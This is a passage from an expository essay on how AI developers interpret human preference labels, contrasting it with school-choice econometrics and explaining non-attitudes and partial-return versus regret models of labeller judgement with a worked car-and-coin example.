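All the corrections assume that a preference exists before the person reports it. Ghafouri and colleagues dispute this for much of the feedback that developers collect. They place responses on a spectrum from non-attitudes, which contain no information about what the person wants, to genuine preferences. Answers that people construct on the spot, from cues such as the wording of the question, fall in between. They argue that developers should check whether responses express preferences before deciding how to combine them. Modelling a labeller's incentives cannot recover her view on whether a joke is harmful if she doesn't have one.

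Econometricians face a milder version of the problem. Che and colleagues acknowledge that the standard model treats applicants' preferences as fixed and known to them from the start, which is unlikely when there are many schools and learning about each one takes effort. A growing number of studies therefore model applicants as learning over time. In these models, an early ranking reflects what an applicant knows so far. If she later changes it, the change is evidence about what she learned and doesn't imply that she never had a preference.

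This reply works only if further information would lead people towards a stable view. Suppose 60% of labellers first prefer medical answer a to answer b. After a doctor explains an error in b, 80% prefer a, and the figure stays at 80% however the developer words the question. A learning model would describe these labellers well. Now suppose 60% prefer a when asked which answer is more helpful, but only 40% do when asked which is less worrying, and explanations don't change either figure. Some labellers may reasonably distinguish between the two questions. But if the developer meant both to measure overall preference, the developer can't infer one from the answers. Ghafouri and colleagues say that such failures are common for judgements about values, where there may be no equivalent of the doctor's explanation.

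### Training people to fit the model

Researchers who study school choice usually have to adapt their models to what applicants did, but AI developers can also try to change how labellers answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this for tasks with several steps, where people can judge a sequence of actions in more than one way.

In a simplified version of their example, a car loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for collecting a coin, and gains 50 for reaching its goal, which is 10 moves away. In the first clip, the car makes three moves away from the goal and collects a coin. In the second, it makes three moves towards the goal. The partial-return model assumes that people add up the points within each clip, so it predicts that they will prefer the first, which scores −2, to the second, which scores −3. The regret model assumes that people judge each clip by how far it falls short of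 the best possible play. The first clip leaves the car 13 moves from the goal, so its final score can be at most −2 − 13 + 50 = 35. The second leaves it 7 moves away, with a possible final score of 40, so this model predicts that people will prefer the second clip.

If a labeller thinks ahead and picks the second clip, a learner that assumes partial return will wrongly infer that she dislikes coins, because both clips contain three moves and their partial returns differ only by the coin.

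Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues gave their subjects a known reward and tried to make them follow one model or the other. Showing people the calculated score for each clip brought their answers close to the intended model. This was a proof of concept, since developers would need to know the reward already to calculate the scores. Training people to apply a particular model also worked well, and developers could do this in practice. But when subjects had to apply the training in a new setting, their answers followed neither model, perhaps because the task was too tiring. Changing only the wording of the question had a significant effect for some models and settings but not for others.

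The method matters more for agents that carry out long tasks than for single responses from a language model, where the different models of preference largely coincide. It also addresses only how people turn their preferences into answers, so a panel member who wants to influence the result could understand the intended model and still misreport. The experimenters could check whether training helped people express the reward because they had chosen it themselves, but a developer who trains labellers to judge by a rule cannot easily tell whether their answers now express their own preferences more clearly or just repeat the rule.
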